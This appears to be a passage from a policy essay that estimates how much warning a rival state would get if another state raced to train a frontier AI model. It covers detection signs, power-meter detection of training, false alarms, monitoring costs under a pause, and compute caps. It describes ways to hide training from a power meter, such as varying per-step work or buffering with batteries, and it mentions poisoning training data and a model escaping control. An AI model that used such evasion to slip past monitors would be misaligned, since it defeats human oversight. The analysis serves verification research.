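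It is harder to predict how many people would stay. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, which also shows that a whole team could change employers almost at once if it wanted to. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided within about three months not to renew the contract, but kept working on the project until the contract ran out. Even a successful protest can therefore come too late to stop a breakout that takes a few months.

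Departures also take away knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why an earlier training run failed. Suppose a project depends on ten specialties, three people know each one, and 30% of the staff leave at random. The chance that all three experts in a given specialty leave is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and the chance that the project loses at least one whole specialty is

$$1-(1-0.3^3)^{10}\approx 24\%.$$

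With only two experts in each specialty, it would be 61%. The inputs are invented, and departures are rarely random. People who work together may leave together, which would make such a loss more likely.

The project could recover some of this knowledge by hiring from another company or having AI agents search old code and records. Harris and Harris write that experts can pass on a valuable trade secret in a ten-minute conversation and save the recipient months of experiments. A leak could likewise save a rival months of experiments, shortening the state's lead without delaying its project.

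Resignations and refusals might delay the project by one to three months if most of the company's staff were willing to join, though this too is an assumption. If most of them refused, the state would have to recruit a new team, and the delay could approach the 9 to 24 months in the table. A rival can't know in advance which would happen, so a cautious estimate of breakout time should assume that an existing company agrees to do the work and that most of its staff stay.

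## How much of the breakout time would a rival have as warning?

A state can start sooner if it keeps its team in their own offices and uses existing data centers and models, and each of these choices also gives outsiders less to notice. A rival can watch a new data center being built for months on satellite images, but a state that breaks out with the chips, models and staff it already has skips most of the visible steps.

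### What each route would show

When a state converts data centers, customers may be the first to notice. They would get slower answers, tighter usage limits or higher prices, all of which a foreign agency can measure by buying a subscription. China would find it hard to avoid disrupting customers, because a million-chip project would take about a third of its stock. The United States could disrupt them less by taking most of the chips from companies' own experiments. A rival might also detect orders and contractors for new switches and cables, but a state in a hurry would choose campuses that don't need them.

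Satellites are better at finding data centers than at showing what they do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for classifying satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of a hidden site with 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which would make it hard to conceal, although a reactor like those on aircraft carriers could power it off the grid. A rival would already know where a converted campus is, but the roof and cooling towers look the same whatever the chips are computing.

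Continuing to train a commercial model would give outsiders even fewer signs. Companies do this all the time, and much of the work needs no conversion. A state that already controls the chips also has little to buy, so financial and procurement intelligence would reveal less. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers such intelligence well suited to uncovering illicit training because a secret project needs so much hardware. It puts the cost of secretly developing a model on the scale of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 at about $441 million. Outsiders might eventually notice that a company had stopped releasing better models, but that would take months.

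From the outside, automated research looks like serving customers, because the chips run inference in both cases. The public would have somewhat less capacity to use, but neither satellite images nor power readings could show what the agents were working on.

Moving staff produces some of the earliest signs, because it happens during preparation. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb program. A company that keeps its researchers in place would give smaller clues, such as canceled conference talks, stricter security, or foreign colleagues leaving the team.

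Human sources are the most useful, because they can explain why the chips or the people moved. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews. A source can also tell inspectors where to go. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites as a precedent the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia each allowed at their nuclear sites. Inspectors who spread 18 visits a year at random over 50 large campuses would have about a 7% chance of reaching a particular campus during a 72-day run. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival could also spy on most AI companies through just one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone.

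| Sign | Earliest stage | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Key researchers stop publishing or traveling | Preparation | A new job, commercial secrecy |
| Orders for switches, cables or storage | Preparation | A routine upgrade |
| Slower or more expensive service | Conversion | A product launch, an outage, a surge in demand |
| A training rhythm in the site's power use | Training | Permitted training, some batch jobs |
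| No better public models | Months into training | A failed run, a safety delay |
| An insider's account | Any | A mistake or deliberate deception |

Nearly all the early signs of a breakout also occur when a company prepares a product release. Only an insider's account could reliably tell the two apart, and a rival can't count on having an insider.

### A power meter that recognizes training

A rival with more access could look for training directly. In ordinary training, the chips regularly pause to exchange results, which makes the site's power use rise and fall about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. They tested it on simulated data from a site that was supposed to be serving customers. With at least two power readings a second, the method detected at least 96%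 of training runs from five minutes of data, and it gave false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods with no large run.

They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked well, which was to vary drastically how much work the chips did in each step. In its strongest form, this hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the detection method still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a test with a very small language model, hiding the rhythm also took 93% more computing to reach the same result. If that held for frontier models, a 145-day run would take about 280 days, so the rival would gain time even if the hiding worked.

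These results still need testing at a real data center. The meter detects a rhythm, so some batch jobs that serve customers could trigger false alarms. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth the rhythm away, though a second meter on the battery would reveal it. The method would also miss the inference in reinforcement learning and any training that doesn't synchronize the chips. If companies may legally train some models, the rhythm alone doesn't show whether a run is forbidden. The state also has to let its rival install the meter, which it is unlikely to do without an agreement.

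### The observability dispute

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may not see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. He gives four reasons. Counting chips and data centers is a poor measure of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much as a new data center. Progress may come in bursts too quick for spies and inspectors to follow. At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, some at several sites, and a rival would have to watch them all. Spying can itself cause a crisis, since the documents that reveal a rival's progress also help the thief catch up.

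Arnold's best evidence is that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though DeepSeek had published V3, the model R1 was built on, a month earlier. If governments can miss the significance of a model that anyone can download, they could easily miss a better algorithm that a company keeps secret.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. Poor visibility would push states toward early or mistaken escalation, and they expect inspections, talks and an agreed escalation ladder to make that less likely. They add that a state that fortifies its project and refuses to open it would give rivals ample evidence of its intentions.

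That is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to no plan at all, but it doesn't shorten the detection delay, which is the same whether MAIM or the technology causes the poor visibility. A refusal to admit inspectors is also weaker evidence than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, because a government may be protecting ordinary commercial or military secrets.

### False alarms

Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. How often such mistakes would happen depends mostly on how rare breakouts are compared with innocent changes. Let $p$ be the chance of a breakout in a year, $d$ the share of breakouts that set off an alarm, $n$ the number of large but innocent shifts of computing in a year, and $f$ the share of those that set off an alarm. The share of alarms that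 are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+n\,f}.$$

Suppose the chance of a breakout is 2% a year, and companies make 40 large shifts a year for ordinary reasons. An alarm that catches 90% of breakouts and goes off for 5% of these ordinary shifts would sound about twice a year, and fewer than 1% of those alarms would be for a real breakout.

The rival can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If it also requires a second sign, which appears in 80% of breakouts and 5% of innocent shifts, about 13% of its alarms are real. If it then waits for an insider's account, which it gets in 50% of breakouts and wrongly in 2% of innocent shifts, the share rises to 78%. But it now catches only 36% of breakouts, and each check may take weeks. The inputs are invented, and the calculation treats the signs as independent, which is optimistic because a company that is only preparing a release may slow its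 service, reassign its engineers and stop publishing all at once.

The power meter has a similar problem. If it raised a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods, one site would have about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine many periods before raising an alarm, which cuts the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% for a whole run. This reduces false alarms from random errors, but permitted training can still trigger the alarm.

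### Iklé's question

A correct finding is useful only if the rival can act on it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought negotiators focused too much on catching violations and too little on what would follow. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences of being caught to outweigh the gains from cheating. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961).

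Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to cheating. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the treaty. Iklé expected them to deter poorly, because a cheater who gets caught is no worse off than before. He described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off, but the injured country has to spend more on defense and risk a faster arms race. Iklé also doubted that world opinion would have much effect, since people forget quickly.

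In AI, the restorative response is for the rival to resume its own training. This is even weaker than Iklé's version, because the cheater keeps its head start. Preventive sabotage is meant to take away the cheater's gain, which should deter better if it works. But Iklé assumed that the injured country could still punish the cheater later, and a state that achieved lasting dominance might be beyond punishment.

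Iklé also wanted evidence of a violation to strike the public as authoritative and impartial. Roberts notes that the United States has often failed to persuade other countries. After it bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, for example, it apparently couldn't convince critics that the plant had been making weapons. It would be even harder to show the public evidence that a company's chips are training a forbidden model.

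### How long each response takes

Hendrycks and colleagues don't give times for the attacks in their escalation ladder. The times in the table are assumptions, except the time for a matching effort, which comes from the breakout times calculated for a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Response | Time after a finding | Effect once the state has copied the finished weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | 2–6 weeks | Might limit how the state uses the model |
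| Matching effort | 4–9 months | Still works if the lead isn't decisive |
| Cyber sabotage with access already in place | 1–4 weeks | Small |
| Cyber sabotage without it | 3–12 months | Small |
| Missile strike | 1–2 weeks | Small, unless it destroys much of the inference fleet |

Diplomacy would be this quick only if leaders dealt with each other directly. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that a US–China treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects the two presidents to make a deal only after an AI disaster that kills people, and warns that the technology to verify China's compliance doesn't exist yet.

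A matching effort takes about as long as the breakout, so the rival finishes later by roughly the time it takes to detect the breakout and decide to respond. Matching is easier for the United States, which has spare chips.

Besides corrupting weights, hackers could sabotage a project by poisoning the training data or breaking the software that handles faulty chips. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is unpredictable enough for a developer to mistake an attack for bad luck. But that unpredictability also makes it hard for the attacker to know whether the sabotage worked.

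A missile strike is fast once a government decides on it, but few governments would begin with one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows narrowly targeted airstrikes only as a last resort, after all diplomacy has failed. A rival that follows this rule needs time for diplomacy as well as the strike.

The effect of an attack depends on whether training has finished. During a run, the state can send a saved copy of the partly trained model to another site in a few hours, but it needs a similar cluster to continue training. The United States could probably have another campus ready in one to three weeks. China has far fewer large sites and might lose months.

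A rival planning sabotage or a limited strike would, in practice, have to act before training ends. After that, the state can send the finished weights anywhere in minutes and run the model on a few racks of chips. To stop it, the rival would have to attack data centers across the country, including the commercial sites that Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare. Destroying only some of them would still reduce how many copies the state could run.

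### Restraint as AGI approaches

The rival can also hope that the threat of a response will deter the state from cheating at all. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models this as a game in two stages. First, each country chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, each country complies, races openly or cheats in secret.

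Domestic oversight matters because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, since a cheater would share the danger it creates, but only the risk of detection can deter a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first. Verification deters less as AGI seems to get closer, because there is less time left to punish a cheater.

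A simplified calculation, separate from RAND's, illustrates this. Suppose cheating brings a gain worth six months of cooperation, and a cheater has a 50% chance of being caught and losing all future cooperation. The threat of that loss deters cheating only if more than 12 months of cooperation remain. If both countries expect AGI in eight months, the chance of detection has to exceed 75%. If they expect it in five, even certain detection isn't enough to deter cheating.

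*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game played once by the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. If the game is repeated, it becomes more like the one-shot version as AGI approaches, because the countries have less future cooperation to protect. Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend agreeing in advance, while a country can still lose something by refusing, on measures that tie its position after AGI to its conduct before. Mazarr likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay.

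RAND's model assumes that two rival states each act as a single decision-maker and that the game ends when AGI arrives. Real governments are divided, and AGI has no clear point of arrival. But the model's result depends on when states believe AGI will arrive, so confident predictions by company leaders could weaken restraint well before the technology is ready.

### What monitoring gives away

Better monitoring would shorten the detection delay, but it would also expose more of the monitored state's secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

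An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, argues that AI makes this problem worse. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are computing. The answers could show them how quickly the country can mobilize its computing and where its bottlenecks are, which is most of what they need to estimate its breakout time. Better AI would also let inspectors extract more secrets from harmless-looking records, including ones collected years earlier.

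The article proposes designing the monitoring to show whether a country is complying without revealing anything else, and to let that country check what the inspectors collected. It acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. A power meter reveals less than an inspection, but its readings would still show when a company trains a model and how fast each training step runs.

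The article also treats an agreement to provide warning as weaker than a cap, since both sides may keep developing AI. According to the article, such an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last. This is awkward for MAIM because a leader that thought its lead could become decisive would have the least reason to give warning when its rival most needed it.

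### From decision to response

The timeline below combines these delays for one case. A state uses a million H100 equivalents for a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, starting from an existing model whose training already accounts for half of that computation. The remaining training takes 145 days, and preparation, conversion and testing take two weeks each. The rival's dates are assumptions, and the rival tries its responses one after another.

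| Day | State | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decides to break out and prepares | Sees nothing unusual |
| 14 | Starts converting data centers | |
| 21 | | Notices slower customer service |
| 28 | Starts training | |
| 75 | | Has a finding it is willing to act on |
| 103 | | Gives up on diplomacy |
| 131 | | Concludes that cyber sabotage has failed |
| 145 | | Strikes the campus |
| 173 | Would have finished training | |
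| 187 | Would have finished testing | |

The rival has 112 days of warning, or 60% of the breakout time. It spends 70 of those days responding and strikes four weeks before training ends. In the next table, the rival's dates stay the same and the state's starting point changes.

| Run | Breakout time | Warning time | Share of breakout time | Strike on day 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP from scratch | 259 days | 184 days | 71% | 114 days early |
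| Half already done | 187 days | 112 days | 60% | 42 days early |
| Three-quarters already done | 114 days | 39 days | 34% | 31 days late |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three-quarters already done | 49 days | None | 0% | 96 days late |

A power meter and a quick inspection might bring the finding forward to day 35. In the 114-day case, a 70-day response would then lead to a strike on day 105. Testing would still be under way, but training would have ended five days earlier, so the state could already have copied the weights. In the 49-day case, a 70-day response would come too late even if detection were instant.

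Automated research could leave a rival with no warning even if the breakout takes longer. In the example where agents spend four months making training four times as efficient, the large training run starts on about day 122 and ends on day 158. If the rival gets its first usable sign when that run starts and again needs 54 days to confirm it, confirmation comes 18 days after training ends.

The rival could save time by skipping diplomacy and sabotage. In the 114-day case, a strike two weeks after the finding would come on day 89, with 11 days of training left. But the rival would be bombing another country's data center without first asking for an explanation, and the finding could still be a false alarm. A shorter breakout time would give the rival more reason to take that risk.

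## Does growth in civilian computing shorten the warning?

The timeline above assumed a million H100 equivalents, about 4% of the American stock in mid-2026. The stock has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate 4% would be about 2.6 million in mid-2027. By the run-time formula, doubling the chips halves the time a given run takes, until some other limit takes over. The table keeps the rival's dates from the earlier timeline, with a finding on day 75 and a strike on day 145.

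| Chips | Training for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | With six weeks of other work | Strike on day 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 290 days | 332 days | 187 days early |
| 1 million | 145 days | 187 days | 42 days early |
| 2 million | 72 days | 114 days | 31 days late |
| 4 million | about 60 days | about 102 days | about 43 days late |

Going from one million chips to two million shortens the breakout time by 73 days, so a strike that would have been in time comes too late. Going from two million to four million saves only about 12 more days, because a run of this size can't efficiently use many more than 2.3 to 2.5 million chips, and preparation, conversion and testing take six weeks however many chips the state has. The United States already has far more chips than that, so further American growth would do little to shorten this run. Growth matters more for China. If its stock also grows 2.6-fold,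 in a year it would need less than a third of its chips for the run instead of three-quarters.

Growth can also shorten the warning by making a breakout harder to notice. A million chips is about a third of China's stock now, but at that pace it would be 13% after one year and 5% after two. Customers would then be much less likely to see slower service if the state took that many chips.

All of this assumes that the computing needed to match the frontier stays fixed. The computing used for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the stock of chips. The time a state would need to match its rival's newest model, using a constant share of its chips, would therefore nearly double each year. An agreement that limits training removes this protection, because the computing needed stops growing while chips keep accumulating.

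### Catch-up time during a pause

Gan's model, in which a follower secretly carries on during a pause, also gives the rate at which the warning shrinks in that situation. The follower progresses through its own research, at speed $a$, and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction $\delta$ of the capability gap $G$ each month. While the leader stands still, the gap changes at the rate

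$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-(a+\delta G).$$

If the gap starts at $G_0$, it reaches zero after

$$T=\frac{\ln(1+r)}{\delta},\qquad r=\frac{\delta G_0}{a}.$$

Here $r$ is how much faster diffusion is than the follower's own research when the leader stops. (It has nothing to do with the $r$ in the software feedback condition.)

Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. In the simple formula, these assumptions give an $r$ of about 3.9 and a $\delta$ of about 13% a month. Without diffusion, the follower would need about 30 months. In the full model, where research also speeds up as computing and capability grow, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of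 the follower's progress at the start.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same gap to close but does its own research twice as fast, which halves $r$. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months if cheating starts after one year and 5.1 months if it starts after two. The full model gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

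Any fixed standard for inspections becomes less adequate as the time needed to catch up shrinks. A guarantee to detect cheating within a year is enough on the first day of the pause, because catching up then takes 12 months. If the follower starts cheating a year later and inspectors find out after ten months, they have met the standard, but the follower caught up more than a month before they found out.

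### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

A shorter catch-up time doesn't end an agreement by itself, because the countries can pay for better monitoring. Gan asks when they would no longer be willing to pay. The response window $w$ is the catch-up time minus the leader's restart time, and the main example sets the restart time to zero. The monitoring intensity $m$ is the average number of findings per month while someone is cheating. The chance that a cheater gets through the whole window without a finding is then $e^{-mw}$.

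In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before it pays for monitoring, an open race is worth 1.0, and a breakout that the rival doesn't answer is worth 3.2. A cheater gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if somebody does. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$e^{-mw}\le\frac{2.5-1.0}{3.2-1.0}=0.68,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ge\frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Monitoring that produces $m$ findings a month lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and cooperation raises it by 1.5 over an open race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. A rate that meets both conditions exists only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

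| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Findings per month needed | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating is still technically possible, but its burden on each country would outweigh what that country gains from the agreement. There is no visible sign of this change, because neither country has improved its models and the gap between them is the same as on the first day.

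### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Computing grows 2.6-fold a year | about 26 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
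| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never starts |

The third row comes from refitting Gan's equations to the same starting lag and catch-up time. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, faster than Epoch AI's recent estimates. Growth could slow further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in smaller steps while they wait to see returns, and that larger projects take longer to build. Slower growth postpones the date by months, but the date still arrives if computing keeps growing and nothing else changes.

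Cheaper monitoring helps because the countries can buy more of it before the cost exceeds their gain. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8 of the planned 36. After that, a cheater could not catch up before the pause is due to end, so the scheduled restart protects the leader.

Under matched safety research, the countries agree to do equal amounts of it and verify it together with the pause. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the risk in the game raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the window the agreement needs from 6.89 to 5.44 months. The follower could catch up just as fast, but cheating would be less tempting and both countries would do more to prevent it. The gain disappears if checking the safety research raises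 the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

The leader could also try to slow the follower down. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security, lengthens the catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as limits on hardware might do, lengthens it only to 13.3. By month 24 of the pause, slowing growth helps more. The same equations then give a catch-up time of about 9.4 months with half the growth and 6.5 with half the diffusion.

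### Rivals that are more alike

A follower that has as much computing as the leader, but is still six months behind and relies only on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months from the first day. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

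The follower in the main example is much weaker than China. It researches at 13% of the leader's pace, which corresponds to having 1.7% of the leader's computing. China has about a seventh of the American computing stock. If its research speed depended on computing in the same way, it would be a little over a third of the American pace. Gan calculates that the agreement lasts until month 8.0 with a follower at 27% of the leader's pace, and until month 2.5 with one at 42%. On those assumptions, the main example's date of month 18.9 is much too optimistic for the United States and China. It would be closer if China still learned most of what it knows from American work, but Gan infers that kind of dependence from the assumed lag and catch-up time and doesn't measure it.

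The leader might cheat too. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, even though growth in computing would also speed up a secret American project. If instead the leader's breakout becomes decisive after as much progress as the first 12 months of full-speed development would bring, the follower's time to respond runs out first and the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

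### How much weight the dates can bear

Like the scenario inputs, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Some inputs hardly affect the date. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to get from automated engineering to the top of the capability scale, the date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

When the agreement holds depends heavily on the assumed risk of an open race. The chance of catastrophe in such a race is 40% in the game but 80% in the scenario's own simulation. At 80%, the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable until after about six months of safety research. The agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With the scenario's lower estimate of 28%, the agreement would end almost as soon as it began.

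The game also assumes that every finding is true. A government that expects dozens of innocent shifts in computing each year would need time to check each alarm, and each month spent checking brings the end date forward. A one-month delay in restarting moves it from 18.9 to 14.8.

The most debatable assumption is that a breakout becomes decisive when the follower catches up with the leader. It is debatable because the leader still finishes first in this calibration. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from. The leader's computing doubles six times during the 36-month pause, which makes its research eight times as fast. Work that would have taken 18 months at the start of the pause then takes 3.6 months.

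The growth in computing that lets the follower catch up sooner therefore also lets the leader recover, and the shorter catch-up time is harmless if only arriving first matters. But if the follower used its temporary lead to disable the leader's data centers, for instance, the leader's faster research would come too late. The model can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because the value of a temporary lead is one of its assumptions.

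### Faster research on more chips

Growth in computing could shorten a breakout even more if AI systems do the research. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson makes this argument against Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China hold back AI software while continuing to add chips. He compares the chips to dry wood stacked inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates.

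The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Under its plan, computing grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement broke down in 2033, progress that would once have taken a year would take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the same progress would take less than a day. The square-root rule in Gan's model gives smaller speedups, 10-fold in 2033 and 100-fold in 2040, but the year of progress would still take only about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

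These times are probably too short. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, extra chips won't shorten the wait. If such waits make up 5% of the year and everything else speeds up as Davidson says, the year shrinks to 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. That removes most of the difference between the two dates, but the rival in the timeline needed 54 days to confirm its first suspicion, so the breakout would be over by then in either case.

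Davidson's second point is that as the stock grows, more companies and countries have enough chips for a breakout of their own. This doesn't depend on the speedup. By Epoch AI's median estimates, four American developers were already using at least a million H100 equivalents each at the end of 2025. A rival has to watch all the projects that could break out, and each government has more competitors it might want to get ahead of.

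### The case for a large legal stock

In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues that the legal stock of chips should grow, because algorithms spread to secret projects and chips don't. A secret project can copy better algorithms, but it falls further behind each year if legal progress comes mainly from adding chips.

This argument concerns sneak-out, the use of hidden sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing for a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The central estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery. If that were 0.75% of the world's stock, and the legal stock then grew 2.6-fold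 a year while the secret stock stayed the same, the secret share would fall to about 0.04% after three years.

The secret stock might start out larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) traces nearly 300,000 smuggled H100 equivalents through indictments and investigative reporting. If its median estimate of 660,000 is right, more than half of China's smuggled chips have left no public trace. That would have been about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the project's range. But many of those chips probably serve ordinary customers, and a secret project would have to gather them unnoticed.

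A small share of the world's chips is reassuring only if the danger is that one project gets ahead of the others. By the run-time formula, 1.5 million chips would finish a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 97 days, however many chips everyone else had. If a model trained with that much computing could design a devastating virus or escape control, a larger legal stock would protect people only to the extent that they used it to build defenses. It would also not protect them from the state that controls it.

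### When the rival's own growth helps

The rival's stock of chips also grows, which speeds up any response that relies on chips, such as a matching training run. Diplomacy, sabotage and missile strikes don't speed up in the same way, and in the timeline they took 70 days.

A rival that matches the effort is still behind, because it starts late, and the faster research has become, the more the other side achieves during the delay. After two years of Gan's pause, research is four times as fast as at the start, so beginning ten weeks late puts a rival about as far behind as beginning nine months late would have at the start of the pause. A country with far more chips could still overtake, as the leader does in the model, but one with as many or fewer might never recover.

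Davidson and the AI Futures Project are therefore worried about different violations. Growth in legal computing makes a breakout from declared data centers faster, especially if the level a violator must reach stays fixed under an agreement and the rival would have to respond with something other than chips. It also makes a small secret project less likely to win a race. Which effect matters more depends on how well inspectors can find hidden chips and how quickly they can tell what the declared ones are doing. If inspectors can count chips reliably but can't see what the chips compute, secret stocks stay small and the declared data centers are the greater danger, so growth does more harm than good. If they can see within days that a declared site has begun forbidden work, and someone can stop it in time, growth does much less harm, and its effect on secret projects becomes a stronger reason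 to allow it.

Davidson leans toward holding back chips first and letting software advance slowly, though Forethought's article leaves open which approach is safer. Holding back chips first has two drawbacks: software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and adding chips to models whose reasoning people can read is probably a safer way to improve AI than inventing new designs. The argument for it is that governments could allow more chips later if monitoring worked. If they let the stock grow and monitoring then failed, they would have to persuade companies to destroy data centers and chip factories that had become very valuable.

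## How tight would a cap on civilian computing have to be?

Governments that wanted to hold back chips would have to decide how many each country could keep. The run-time formula can be turned around to estimate this. Suppose a rival needs 90 days to detect a breakout and 90 days to respond, so the training run has to last at least 180 days. The largest stock of chips that guarantees this is

$$N_{\max}=\frac{(1-f)\,C}{(T_{\text{detection}}+T_{\text{response}})\times s\times u}$$

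where $f$ is again the fraction of the computation already done. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from scratch, with the same chip speed and 40% utilization as before,

$$N_{\max}=\frac{5\times10^{26}}{1.56\times10^{7}\times10^{15}\times0.4}\approx 80{,}000.$$

The table compares this limit and three others with the mid-2026 stocks of 23 million H100 equivalents in the United States and 3 million in China. The last column assumes that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, the past rate that Scher and colleagues use. The limit then has to shrink at the same rate.

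| Run | Chips allowed now | Share of US stock | Share of Chinese stock | Chips allowed in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from scratch | 80,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 3,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half done | 40,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 1,500 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP from scratch | 800,000 | 3.5% | 27% | 30,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, half done | 400,000 | 1.7% | 13% | 15,000 |

Huawei's data center at Horinger would use up the 80,000 chips by itself, and OpenAI was using more than twenty times that number at the end of 2025. The Iran deal let Iran keep enriching with about a quarter of its installed centrifuges, whereas even the loosest limit in the table would leave the United States with less than a twentieth of its chips.

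Such low limits would also be hard to check. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, so a hidden site could already exceed the 80,000 limit. They expect inspectors to struggle below about 10,000 even if nobody is hiding anything. If efficiency tripled each year, the 80,000 limit would fall to that level in about two years and the 800,000 limit in about four. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that investigators might be unable to trace about a million of the world's chips to their owners. If one state held most of those, it could exceed any limit in the table without using its declared stock.

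### What the calculation leaves out

Preparation, conversion and testing add time, so they loosen the limit. If they take six weeks that can't overlap with training, the run only has to last 138 days, and the limit rises from 80,000 to about 105,000. If a rival plans sabotage, it has to act before the two weeks of testing begin, so the limit is about 95,000.

Utilization can matter more. If the remaining half of a run is reinforcement learning at 20% utilization, it takes as long as a whole run at 40%, so the limits for a half-finished run double and equal those for a run started from scratch. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve every limit. The limits would be looser for a state that had to repeat a developer's experiments, but not for one that took over an experienced company.

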